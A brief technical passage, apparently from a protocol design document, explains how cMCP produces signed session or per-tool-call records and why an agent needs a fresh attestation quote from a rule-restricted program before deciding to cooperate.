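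By default, cMCP produces one signed record per session, though operators can configure it to produce one per tool call. The record of a finished session can help settle a dispute or inform the next deal, but an agent has to decide whether to cooperate before that record exists. To decide, the agent needs a fresh quote from a program whose rules already restrict what the model can do next.
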